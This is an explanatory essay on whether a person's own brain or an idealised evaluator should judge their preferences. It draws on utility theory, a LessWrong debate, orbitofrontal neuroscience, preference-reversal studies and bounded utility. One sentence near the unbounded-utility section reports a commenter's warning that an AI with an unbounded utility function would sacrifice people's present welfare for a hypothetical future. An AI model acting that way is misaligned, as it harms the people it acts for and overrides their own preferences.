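# Should a person's preferences be evaluated by their own brain or by an idealised evaluator?

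## What the question asks

People's brains forget, tire and take in only a little of the information relevant to a choice. Some writers in decision theory, welfare economics and the philosophy of well-being have concluded that a better-informed judge, real or imagined, could work out what a person prefers more reliably than the person can. Others reply that a preference the person doesn't recognise isn't theirs. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a preference.

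Suppose Maya has seen two flats at the same rent. One is sunny and has a balcony, while the other is plain and looks out on a car park. She takes the sunny one, not knowing that the bar underneath plays music until two in the morning on weeknights. She sleeps badly in noise. A judge who knew about the bar and how much a bad night affects her would have picked the plain flat for her. The judge needn't care about anything that Maya doesn't, since they disagree only because she didn't know about the bar.

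Such a judge is an idealised evaluator, a real or imagined agent who has full information, makes no reasoning errors, and judges options for a person. Philosophers have described several kinds, from an impartial observer to the person's own better-informed self. The case of the bar is easy because Maya would probably thank the judge. It gets harder if she hears about the bar, shrugs, and takes the sunny flat anyway. Then either she is making a mistake or the judge has misread her preferences, and it isn't obvious how to tell which.

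### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. This leaves open whether the ranking consists in what Maya picks, what she would answer if asked, or something that underlies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* describes how disciplines analyse the notion differently, with no single analysis that serves them all. So two people arguing about Maya's preferences may be talking about different things.

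A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For options with uncertain results, the relevant quantity is expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose the sunny flat has a utility of 1 without noise and 0 with noise, and the plain flat has a utility of 0.6. Maya thinks there is perhaps one chance in ten of noise, so for her the sunny flat has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is higher than the plain flat's 0.6. The judge is certain of the noise, so for the judge the sunny flat's expected utility is 0. The plain flat has the higher expected utility once the probability of noise passes 40%. Maya and the judge use the same utility function and differ only in their probabilities.

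The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive numbers like the 0.6 from preferences between gambles. The 1 for the quiet sunny flat and the 0 for the noisy one are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a temperature scale. Maya is then offered a choice between the plain flat for certain and a gamble that gives her the quiet sunny flat with probability p and the noisy one otherwise. She gambles if p is close to 1 and takes the plain flat if p is close to 0. At some value in between, she doesn't mind which she gets. If that value is 0.6, the utility of the plain flat is 0.6.

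The procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, the axioms of the theorem:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
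- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, whatever third thing fills the remaining probability in both gambles.

Continuity guarantees that the point of indifference exists. Independence lets us replace each outcome in any gamble with an equally good gamble between the best outcome and the worst. This reduces the original gamble to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the gamble's expected utility. A person who meets the axioms therefore ranks gambles by expected utility under some function u. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, so it gives no way to compare Maya's 0.6 with anybody else's.

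This theorem about rankings applies only if a person's preferences meet its conditions, and psychologists have often found people breaking those conditions. Even for someone who meets them perfectly, the proof shows only that a utility function can represent her preferences. Maya's brain need not hold the number 0.6 or multiply anything. She might choose by habit, or by rules she learned from her grandmother, and the same function would describe her choices as long as they fitted the axioms. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, made a related complaint about discussions that take individual utility functions for granted. He accepted that an extremely complex utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But infinitely many other methods could model them too, so the possibility of one such model is weak evidence about what is in the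 person.

The literature uses "bounded" in two unrelated senses. Bounded cognition is thinking with limited memory, time, attention and information. A bounded utility function is one whose values never pass some fixed limit. A collector who values every additional stamp as much as her first has the utility function u(n) = n, which has no upper limit, even though she can remember only a few hundred stamps. A flawless reasoner could have u(n) = n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1 however many stamps are collected. So the fact that a brain is finite doesn't show, without further argument, that its utility function is bounded.

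### Storage, evaluation and authority

Someone who asks whether Maya's brain or a judge should evaluate her preferences may be asking about storage, evaluation or authority. The storage question is where the facts that fix her utility function are located, for instance in her brain. The evaluation question is who or what works out what that function implies for a particular option. The authority question is whether a verdict settles what she has reason to want or do.

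Even if everything that fixes a person's preferences is in their brain (and researchers disagree about whether brains store values ready-made or construct them when a choice comes up), it doesn't follow that their brain is the best place to work those preferences out. Similarly, two flatmates might agree to divide the rent in proportion to the floor area of their rooms, then use a calculator to do the division. Their agreement explains why the larger room costs more, but the calculator does the sum better than either of them.

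Evaluating a person's preferences doesn't give the evaluator the authority to override them. A doctor may know, better than the patient does, that the patient would be glad a year from now to have had an operation. But if the patient is a competent adult and refuses, the doctor may not operate, even if the refusal seems foolish.

Authority also doesn't imply either of the others. Suppose Maya goes abroad and authorises her brother to sign a lease for her. His choice binds her even if he is bad at guessing what she would like, and authorising him doesn't make what she would like depend on what he thinks.

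Arguments for idealised evaluators often move from a claim about evaluation to a claim about authority without justifying the step. The reasoning is that the brain is limited and makes errors, that a better-informed agent would make fewer, and that this agent's verdict is therefore what the person *really* prefers and ought to prevail. The first two claims concern evaluation and are hard to deny. The last is about authority, and the word "really" makes it seem to follow from the others. The opposite argument has the same gap. The fact that my preferences are mine, and in my brain, is no reason to think I am good at working out what they imply for a thirty-year mortgage.

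### Actual answers and correct answers

All of this assumes that Maya has a utility function to evaluate. An old forum exchange is useful here because its two sides disagreed about that and pressed each other fairly hard. On 24 September 2009 a member called dclayh posted *The utility curve of the human population* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The post was about how the value of human lives grows with their number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's best-known writer, held that two lives are worth exactly twice as much as one. dclayh thought this a decent approximation for ordinary cases, but argued that an extra person in a large society adds slightly more than a proportional share, because people are useful to one another. If humanity had nearly died out, dclayh thought, a second survivor would matter less than the first. The commenters soon turned to whether people have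 coherent utility functions at all. To judge from the thread's cross-references, the two main disputants were cousin_it and Vladimir Nesov, whose earlier remark on valuing lives had set dclayh thinking.

The discussion began with a complaint that the site had adopted expected utility as another moral code that people would do better to abandon. Nesov replied that people once did arithmetic in their heads and now use calculators, and he wanted some better tool to take over morality from the brain in the same way. He said such a tool is more likely to be right and can handle questions orders of magnitude harder. For now, he added, people should use intuition where it still does better than the tool.

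The calculator comparison works well for evaluation, but it doesn't address the harder question of whether Maya's preferences have a right answer. Anyone can check a calculator with pencil and paper, because 17 × 23 is 391 whoever does the sum, but cousin_it doubted that preferences have a right answer of that kind. He pictured them as a graph, with hypothetical situations as the points and an arrow for each preference between two of them. A real person's graph has gaps, where she has no preference either way, and it can have cycles. A utility function needs a graph with neither, so any procedure for turning her preferences into a utility function has to change something. Different procedures will destroy different parts of what she prefers, and cousin_it saw no reason to think that any one of them is canonical.

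A small example supports his point about cycles. Suppose Maya's list also includes a third, cheap flat. She prefers the sunny flat to the plain one for the light, the plain one to the cheap one for the kitchen, and the cheap one to the sunny one for the money. No three numbers fit these preferences, since the sunny flat's number would have to be higher than itself. Reversing any one of the three answers removes the cycle, but each reversal keeps the other two answers and puts a different flat at the top. Choosing between these reversals takes more than her answers, such as evidence of how firmly she gave each one or what she had in mind at the time.

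He claimed too much about gaps in preferences. Economists can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, counting an option as preferred only when every function in the set ranks it higher. This method preserves the gaps rather than filling them, but it can't represent cyclic preferences, because every function in the set would have to rank the options in a cycle, which no utility function can do.

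Nesov first replied that an expected-utility maximiser with a large enough utility function could imitate any human being, including any cycles in their preferences. He called this claim trivial and useless, since it yields only a surrogate for the person, not an improvement. cousin_it agreed, but because he wanted to represent the structure of the preferences, which copying the behaviour doesn't do. Both had in effect given up arguing that a person has a utility function because one can describe her.

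cousin_it and Nesov disagreed about what a preference is. cousin_it wrote that "whims are all we can observe" and doubted that there was a single right way to make them coherent. Nesov objected that this identifies preference with choice. On his view, asking what someone prefers means comparing enormous formal strategies, each of which fixes what to do after every possible course of observation. Suppose that each day Maya sees one of two things and then does one of two things. A full strategy for ten days has 2,046 entries, and one for thirty days has more than two billion. Nobody can hold two such strategies in mind and say which is better. An interviewer can instead ask yes-or-no questions in English, but the answers lose precision because the questions simplify the real alternatives and the person answering makes mistakes. We should therefore expect incoherent answers. Nesov regards them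 as noise, which doesn't imply that the preference itself is noisy.

cousin_it asked how anyone was to tell the signal from the noise, even in principle. Did Nesov also believe in an ideal market price, which real trading only taints? Nesov said that he didn't understand market prices well enough to take up the analogy, and that he had no solution to offer. He fell back on something more modest. People have a strong sense that they make errors, and when he discovers one of his own he would rather that nobody treated the mistaken answer as correct by definition. A correct answer is one thing and the answer actually given is another, and some of the correct answers he was after belong to questions that no human could physically be asked. Actual answers are trivial to formalise, starting from physics. Formalising correct ones he regarded as a big part of the unsolved problem of building a friendly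 AI.

Nesov seems right that people make errors. Anyone who equates Maya's preference with her choice on Saturday can't describe what happens on Monday night, when she lies awake and says she got it wrong. But this doesn't establish all he needed, because some of Maya's answers can be wrong without there being one complete and coherent ranking that she was trying to report in all of them. Similarly, a trader can misread the price on a screen even though there is no ideal price that all the trades approximate.

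How much work there is for an idealised evaluator depends on whether Nesov or cousin_it is right. If preference is what Nesov took it to be, a person's own brain can't evaluate it in full, because the brain can't even hold the question. On cousin_it's picture, an evaluator that returns a single coherent ranking has chosen one of several possible repairs, and Maya may fairly ask why she should accept that one. More computing power doesn't make the ideal easy to reach either. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay that defends the link between coherence and utility, concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. A powerful machine might still have some circular preferences, and humans might be unable to notice them.

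*The low cost of human preference incoherence* takes a position in between. It still aims to build one adequate synthesis of a person's preferences, but one that keeps the quirks and even some of the biases, on the ground that losing a valid preference is worse than treating a bias as one. The essay compares keeping an odd preference to imposing price controls on bread, where a single naive restriction raises costs a little and the market finds a way around it. If keeping odd preferences does so little harm, an evaluator could leave most of Maya's alone. The policy offers a default for cases where nobody can tell a bias from a preference, but it gives no reason to leave her ignorant of the bar.

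## Whether the brain stores values or constructs them

An outside evaluator could most easily take over Maya's decisions if her brain stored a number for each outcome and her only mistake was combining the numbers badly. The evaluator could then copy the numbers and combine them correctly. Neuroscientists have searched for such numbers since the late 1990s and have found neurons whose firing rises and falls with how much an animal wants what is on offer, but they disagree about whether those neurons store values. Psychologists have found that the value people put on something can depend on how the question is asked.

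### Neurons that follow value

In a 2006 study, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School let monkeys choose between two juices while recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They varied the amounts on offer to measure how much each monkey valued one juice relative to the other. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice picks each about half the time, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey. The experimenters can then check whether a neuron's firing follows this ratio or only the volume of liquid.

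In monkeys choosing between juices, "offer value" cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey took, and "chosen juice" cells responded to which juice that was. Their responses didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so the cells weren't simply preparing a movement. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, later found matching groups of cells in mice, although those cells' responses did depend on the side.

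Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, then found that some neurons respond to one juice in the same way whatever the alternative is. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explained the result with a restaurant menu, where such a neuron would respond to steak in the same way whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. Such signals could prevent cycles in a diner's choices, like the one among Maya's three flats, because each dish would have the same value on every menu.

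Human brain scans suggest that the scale covers more than food. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* summarises the evidence for such a shared scale, though it is sceptical of the idea. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring regions varies with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes. When people had to trade money for views of attractive faces, activity in one part of this area tracked the rate at which they exchanged one for the other. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain's part in economic choice, call such a shared scale a common currency.

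A neuron's activity can track value without affecting the choice, so researchers have also interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that the values encoded there do affect choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between two offers without changing either offer's value. When Kuwabara's team used light to switch off the equivalent area in mice, the relative value of the juices changed erratically and the animals chose less consistently.

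Other experiments suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex does not directly drive choice. The title of *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* states its result. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* used a task for rats that separates choosing from learning, and found that the value signals fed a learning process elsewhere in the brain without directly driving the choice. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced.

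These experiments used different species, tasks and parts of the region, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they support only the limited claim that the orbitofrontal cortex affects some choices between goods, while animals can make other choices without it. A signal for the value of grape juice in a monkey that has chosen between juices many times also doesn't show that a human brain stores a value for a flat the person has never lived in.

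### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that even the juice experiments don't show stored values. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers goods of every kind. An item has this value by itself, not only in comparison with the alternatives. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it needs to, but claim that it doesn't do so by default.

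Much of the case against values in the brain is that people can choose well without them. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and somebody who has to get across town will take the car, but neither has to work out what an orange is worth. Somebody looking for a flat could compare rents first, and compare room sizes only if the rents are about the same. In laboratory studies where people have to uncover information piece by piece, they tend to check one attribute across all the options before moving to the next, which would be odd if they were adding up a total for each option.

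Rules of this kind can produce cycles. Say Maya takes the cheaper flat when the rents differ by more than £50 and the sunnier one otherwise. Flat A costs £1,000 and is the sunniest, flat B costs £960 and is less sunny, and flat C costs £920 and is dark. She takes A over B and B over C for the extra sun, but C over A because it is £80 cheaper. Her rule is simple, stable and quick for an observer to learn, but no utility function over the flats can reproduce her choices.

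Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the neural recordings. In an early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better, and strongly to B when the alternative was worse. When experimenters show two options one after the other, the response to the second depends on the difference in value between them. Such a signal looks more like the result of a comparison than a value that goes into one. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some studies found responses to an option that stayed the same whatever the alternatives, but say most findings suggest that neurons encode an option's value relative to the alternatives.

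But a relative code in one group of neurons needn't make the preference relative. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, studied offer value cells, which respond less steeply when the values on offer span a wider range. Without correction, this would bias choices arbitrarily. Yet the monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so some later step in the circuit must correct for it.

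A harder problem is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices, including attention, will correlate with it. To tell neurons that encode value from neurons that encode preference, they would need a case in which value and preference differ, but they have no measure of value that doesn't rely on preference. As a partial solution, Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the signals add up. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce much the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. An outside evaluator with a brain scanner would face the same difficulty, because it would have to calibrate the scans against the choices it hoped to correct.

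They propose instead that the brain often learns directly what to do. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard learning method strengthens whichever action turns out better than expected and weakens the others, and it may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. An animal with these weights always pulls the third lever, which gets it as much juice as any other policy would. But the weights no longer show that the fourth lever is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. If the third lever broke, an evaluator that copied these weights would have no basis for choosing among the other three.

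One experiment that Hayden and Niv describe suggests that people do something similar. Participants learned which of two options paid out more often, and separately which of two others penalised them less often. The experimenters then had them choose between the worse of the paying options and the better of the penalising ones. Participants tended to choose the penalising option, even though the other could only pay them. This would be strange if they had learned what each option was worth, but it makes sense if they had learned which option to take and which to avoid in each original pair. So the brain can store stable information about what a person will choose that can't be used as a utility function.

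### Adding a third option

There is a middle possibility, in which the brain has values for things but distorts them when it compares them. The best-known proposal is divisive normalisation. Neurons can fire only over a limited range, and Dean (2022), in *Choice Set Effects*, compares the problem to seeing in both very bright and very dark places. A fixed scale would crowd everything at the top or bottom of the range, so the visual system scales its response to the surroundings. If the brain treats value in the same way, its response to option i is

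Rᵢ = K × Vᵢ / (σ + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ)

where Vᵢ is the option's value, K sets the scale of the firing, σ is a constant, and each w is the weight of one of the options on offer.

If K = 100, σ = 1 and every w = 1, and the only options are a chocolate bar with a value of 5 and a bag of crisps with a value of 4, the denominator is 10 and the responses are 50 and 40. Adding a box of raisins with a value of 2.5 raises the denominator to 12.5 and lowers the first two responses to 40 and 32. The response to the chocolate is still larger than the response to the crisps, but by 8 instead of 10.

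This matters only because neurons are noisy, and noise is more likely to reverse a smaller gap. If each response varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10, the chocolate's signal is higher than the crisps' about 76% of the time without the raisins and about 71% with them. Standard models of noisy choice don't allow this effect. In them, the raisins can draw choices away from the other snacks only by being chosen themselves, and in the simplest model they don't change the odds of choosing chocolate over crisps.

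In *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (2013), Louie, Khaw and Glimcher tested the prediction on 40 people. Participants first bid for each of 30 snacks in an auction that gave them a reason to bid honestly, then chose repeatedly from sets of three. The more they valued the worst snack in a set, the less reliably they picked the better of the other two. Monkeys showed the same effect.

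Louie's finding that the value of a third option affects how accurately people choose between the best two did not replicate. Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, ran a preregistered experiment with Louie's original materials and analysed data from 102 participants. In a regression predicting correct choices between the top two snacks, the coefficient was 1.11 for the value of the best snack, −0.81 for the second-best and −0.01 for the third, which was indistinguishable from zero. When they split the trials as Louie's team had, accuracy was 70.8% with a high-value third snack and 70.2% with a low-value one. A second experiment, with 37 participants and an eye tracker, gave strong statistical evidence of no effect.

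They also found a likely flaw in the original measure, which divided the third snack's value by the average of the other two. If the third snack is worth 1, a score of 0.8 means the top two add up to 2.5, and since each is worth more than 1, they must differ by less than 0.5. A score of 0.4 means they add up to 5 and can differ by almost 3. High scores therefore tend to occur when the top two snacks are close in value, which makes the choice hard regardless of the third. In simulations without normalisation, a simple comparison using this measure found an effect more than 27% of the time, against about 2% when using the third snack's plain value.

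Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020), two of whom were on the original team, replied in *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*. Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020), in *How does value distract?*, found the failed replication convincing but noted that it didn't undermine the monkey results. They discuss an explanation based on attention, in which valuable distractors hold people's gaze for longer. This would fit the new finding that people took longer to choose when the third snack was better, but it can't easily explain the monkey results, because the monkeys chose about ten times faster than the people and showed a stronger effect.

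Recordings from monkeys partly support the formula. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, it described neurons' firing well when the animals chose freely, but poorly when only one option could yield a reward. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that it describes poorly how people learn values from rewards. The evidence that normalization changes human choices is therefore weak. Even if it did change them, this wouldn't help sceptics about stored values much, because the formula starts from a value for each option. An evaluator that knew those values could leave out the denominator, so the raisins wouldn't affect its choice.

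### When the question changes the answer

The behavioural evidence is harder to reconcile with a single stored scale. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between two bets in a series of pairs. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other was a long shot at a larger one. The students later priced each bet separately. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet over it.

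The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had no reason to answer carefully. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they repeated the experiment with real money. One pair of bets offered a choice between a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise, and an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. The bets are worth about $3.86 and $3.85 on average. Paid participants who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for unpaid ones. People who had chosen the long shot priced the safer bet higher little more than a tenth of the time. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern.

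If people looked up one value for each bet, their choice between two bets should agree with the prices they put on them. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) that most reversals came from overpricing the long shot. People seem to give too much weight to the prize when they name a price, because both are in dollars, and to pay more attention to the odds when they choose between bets. As Hayden and Niv recount, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them. On this view, a person who always gives the same answer may be using a process that reliably produces that answer rather than retrieving a stored one.

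In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, and to say whether they would buy each of six products for that many dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. The fifth with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. So they had a firm view of which product was worth more, but little idea what either was worth in dollars.

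Later experiments found much weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of Ariely's experiments, on payment for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An irrelevant number can probably change what people will pay somewhat, at least for things they seldom buy, but the threefold gap for the keyboard is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

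In the best-known survey on quantities, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to have oil ponds covered so that migrating birds would not drown in them. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and others have suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on the feeling, so the number of birds has little effect on their answer. Limits on how well a brain can represent large numbers may also contribute. Another possibility is that people see about $80 as their share of helping birds, however many there are.

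Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the damages it might owe depended partly on surveys of this kind. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in *Contingent Valuation* (1994) that answers to such surveys don't measure preferences for the thing being valued. Michael Hanemann replied in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994) that the bird survey was a poor test. The survey had also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so respondents who went by the percentages had little reason to treat the three cases differently. Many other surveys have found that people offer to pay more for larger quantities, though often not in proportion. The bird survey therefore shows that answers can almost completely fail to reflect quantity, but it doesn't show that people don't care about quantity.

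### What an evaluator could copy

Suppose first that the brain stores values, as the juice experiments suggest it does for juice. An evaluator could then copy them and do the arithmetic better than the person, as the calculator does with the flatmates' rent. It would still need to know when the copy was out of date, since a monkey that has drunk its fill of one juice no longer values it as before. It would also have nothing to copy for an option the person had never encountered, unless the brain stored values for the option's parts.

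The values may be only partly stored. Sotala described one theory of this kind, decision field theory, which he said he had learned about only two days earlier. In one of his examples, action A gains 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while B loses 500 in the first case and gains 500 in the second. A looks better while a person thinks about the first event, and B looks better while she thinks about the second. Her preference shifts back and forth until one action builds up enough support. If she is in a hurry, she tends to choose the action she favoured at the start.

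The payoffs stay fixed throughout, so an evaluator could keep them and discard the wandering attention. If the two events are equally likely, it would rate A and B equally, though the person always picks one. Sotala saw this possibility but doubted that people's payoffs stay fixed. The choices of Ariely's students suggest another way for values to be partly stored. An evaluator could trust their ranking of the keyboard above the trackball, but should be wary of any particular price they put on either.

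This requires judging which part of the process belongs to the person and which part is interference. The raisins are easy to treat as interference, but the two bets are harder because people care about getting both the choice and the price right, and the data don't show which to discard. It is also an open question whether a reversal is a mistake at all.

If people construct their preferences, a new option may have no value to find until somebody asks. The evaluator could still copy the construction, but it would have to decide whether to ask for a choice or a price, and which other options to include. For the two bets, those decisions can determine which one ranks higher. With more computing power, the evaluator could run every version of the question and see where the answers agree. They will probably agree about the orange and the car. Where they don't, the evaluator can report the disagreement,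 but it can't claim to have found a preference the person already had.

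## What a finite brain can represent and compute

A brain has limited memory and time, whether it stores values or constructs them. Those limits may only make people worse at working out what they prefer, in which case a larger computer could help them. Or they might restrict which utility functions a person can have. In that case, a computer that reasoned about numbers too large for any human would no longer be reasoning about human preferences.

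One commenter on an old LessWrong post about whether to discount the future argued that a finite brain is very unlikely to have an unbounded utility function. Nearly everyone else who joined the discussion disagreed.

### Saturating signals and enormous numbers

One commenter argued that there is a maximum utility the brain can represent if it does so through the chemicals and nerve impulses that carry pleasure, pain, desire and aversion. Dopamine can only reach a certain concentration, and neurons can only fire so fast. The commenter added that a brain fills about 1,300 cubic centimetres and that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. A 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, would probably record utility finely enough for human decisions.

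One reply was that a utility function only summarises a person's decisions, so a limit on her dopamine needn't appear in it. Another was that dopamine does help to represent utility, but its limit doesn't put a ceiling on utility. Perhaps dopamine rises for a while whenever a person moves to a state she prefers, then falls back to its usual level. A stamp collector could get the same small burst from her tenth stamp and her ten-thousandth. Her dopamine would stay well below its maximum, even though she would always prefer a larger collection.

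This shows that limited dopamine doesn't imply limited utility. It doesn't show that the collector's utility function is unbounded, because the bounded function u(n) = n/(n + 1) ranks collections in the same order as u(n) = n. We can tell the two functions apart only from choices she makes that involve gambles.

The critics also pointed out that a finite statement, such as "Fewer people tortured is better than more, other things being equal", can cover infinitely many cases. Maya could apply it to two eighty-digit numbers by comparing their digits from the left. She would prefer the smaller number even if both caused her the same distress. For numbers too long to read, another commenter used Omega, an all-knowing being from many decision puzzles. Omega will kill either n or 2n people, depending on Maya's answer. She can choose n even though it is too large to define in her lifetime.

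That choice fits a bounded function too, so the commenter added a gamble. Maya now chooses between n deaths for certain and a gamble with a 99.999% chance of 2n deaths and a 0.001% chance of none. If every death is equally bad, the certain deaths have a disutility of n and the gamble has an expected disutility of 0.99999 × 2n = 1.99998n, so the certain deaths are the better option for every n.

Suppose instead that the disutility of n deaths is n/(n + k), which never reaches 1 and is at half its maximum when k people die. The gamble is better when

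0.99999 × 2n/(2n + k) < n/(n + k)

Dividing by n and multiplying out gives 1.99998(n + k) < 2n + k, which simplifies to n > 49,999k. If k is a million, Maya should switch to the gamble at about 50 billion deaths. At that point the disutility is so close to its maximum that doubling the deaths adds almost nothing, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everybody outweighs the increase. Every bounded function on which more deaths are always worse has such a switching point.

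If Maya maximises expected utility and would choose the certain deaths however large n was, her utility function is unbounded. But nobody has observed anyone's choices for every n. The defender of bounded utility objected that one can't extrapolate to infinity from a few cases near zero, and as a point about evidence this seems right. A disutility that rose in proportion to deaths up to 100 billion and then stayed flat would produce the same choices as a linear one whenever at most 100 billion people could die. The defender also cited people's insensitivity to large numbers, but that could come from a utility function that flattens out or from mistakes in applying a steeper one.

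The defender called Omega's appearance a desperate move, arguing that if a person needs a machine to handle the numbers, the resulting preferences are no longer those of a human being. Whether this is right depends on what the machine supplies. If Maya wants as few deaths as possible on average, and Omega tells her that one number is twice the other, then Omega has supplied a fact and the preference is hers. But she may only have reactions to accidents that kill ten people or a hundred. To extend those reactions to larger numbers, something has to determine whether they grow in proportion to the number of deaths or in some other way, and a machine that determined this would be adding to her preferences. The addition could matter a great deal. One commenter warned that an AI with an unbounded utility function, acting for people whose functions were mostly bounded, would sacrifice any amount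 of their present welfare for a wonderful enough future for hypothetical people.

### Rules and tables

A brain can store a rule for rating outcomes instead of storing a rating for each one. Suppose Maya cares about thirty yes-or-no features of a flat, such as whether it has a balcony. These features can combine in 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) ways, and rating one combination a second without stopping would take her 34 years. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, she needs only thirty weights to rate them all. This rule can't express that she wants a balcony only if the flat is sunny. Adding a weight for each of the 435 pairs of features would allow for that, and would bring the total to only 465 numbers.

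Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same kind of reduction for a robot that has views on fifty propositions. A full table of the robot's utilities would have more than a quadrillion entries. If the robot cares about only twenty of the propositions, a table of about a million entries is enough. If the values of those twenty also add up, the robot needs only forty entries, one for the truth and one for the falsehood of each proposition.

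Finite storage therefore excludes only utility functions without a pattern. Sorting every combination of a hundred features into good and bad without a rule would take about 10³⁰ bits of memory, far more than any brain could have. That function would be bounded, since it has only two values, whereas the collector's unbounded function, u(n) = n, can be written in one line.

Storing a rule is often much easier than applying it. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. She wants the money, she can say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic she already knows, but she won't find it in time. Her utility function is complete, and she fails only at evaluating it, which a computer could do for her.

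Calculation takes time and effort, so Schwarz doesn't conclude that people should spend their days calculating. Suppose Maya can turn left, turn right, or stop to work out which is better. If stopping takes time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than stopping. What she values can also save her effort. If she values keeping to her plans or habits, for example, she can often do what is best by her own values just by continuing with them.

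### Finding the best option

With thirty weights, rating any one flat is easy. Finding the best flat is harder if each feature has a price and Maya has a fixed budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Say the bag holds 10 kg. One item is worth £90 and weighs 6 kg, and two others are each worth £70 and weigh 5 kg. An obvious shortcut is to start with the item worth the most per kilo. That is the £90 item, which leaves no room for either of the others, although those two would fit together and be worth £140.

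In the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, each additional item doubles the number of sets to consider. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case without the work growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the value and weight of every item and kept a running total, and pay rose with the value of the bag. Participants knew they wanted the most valuable bag, so any failure was in working out which items to put in it.

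People found the best bag in 37.4% of attempts, with success ranging from under 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. Yet the average bag was worth 97.4% of the maximum, compared with 85.3% for one filled at random. People succeeded less often on problems where they would have to choose more items by trial and error before the value-per-kilo shortcut could correctly fill the rest of the bag. In the example above that number is one, because the shortcut selects the other £70 item once the first is in. People tended to start with the items the shortcut would select, and they seldom removed an item they had put in early.

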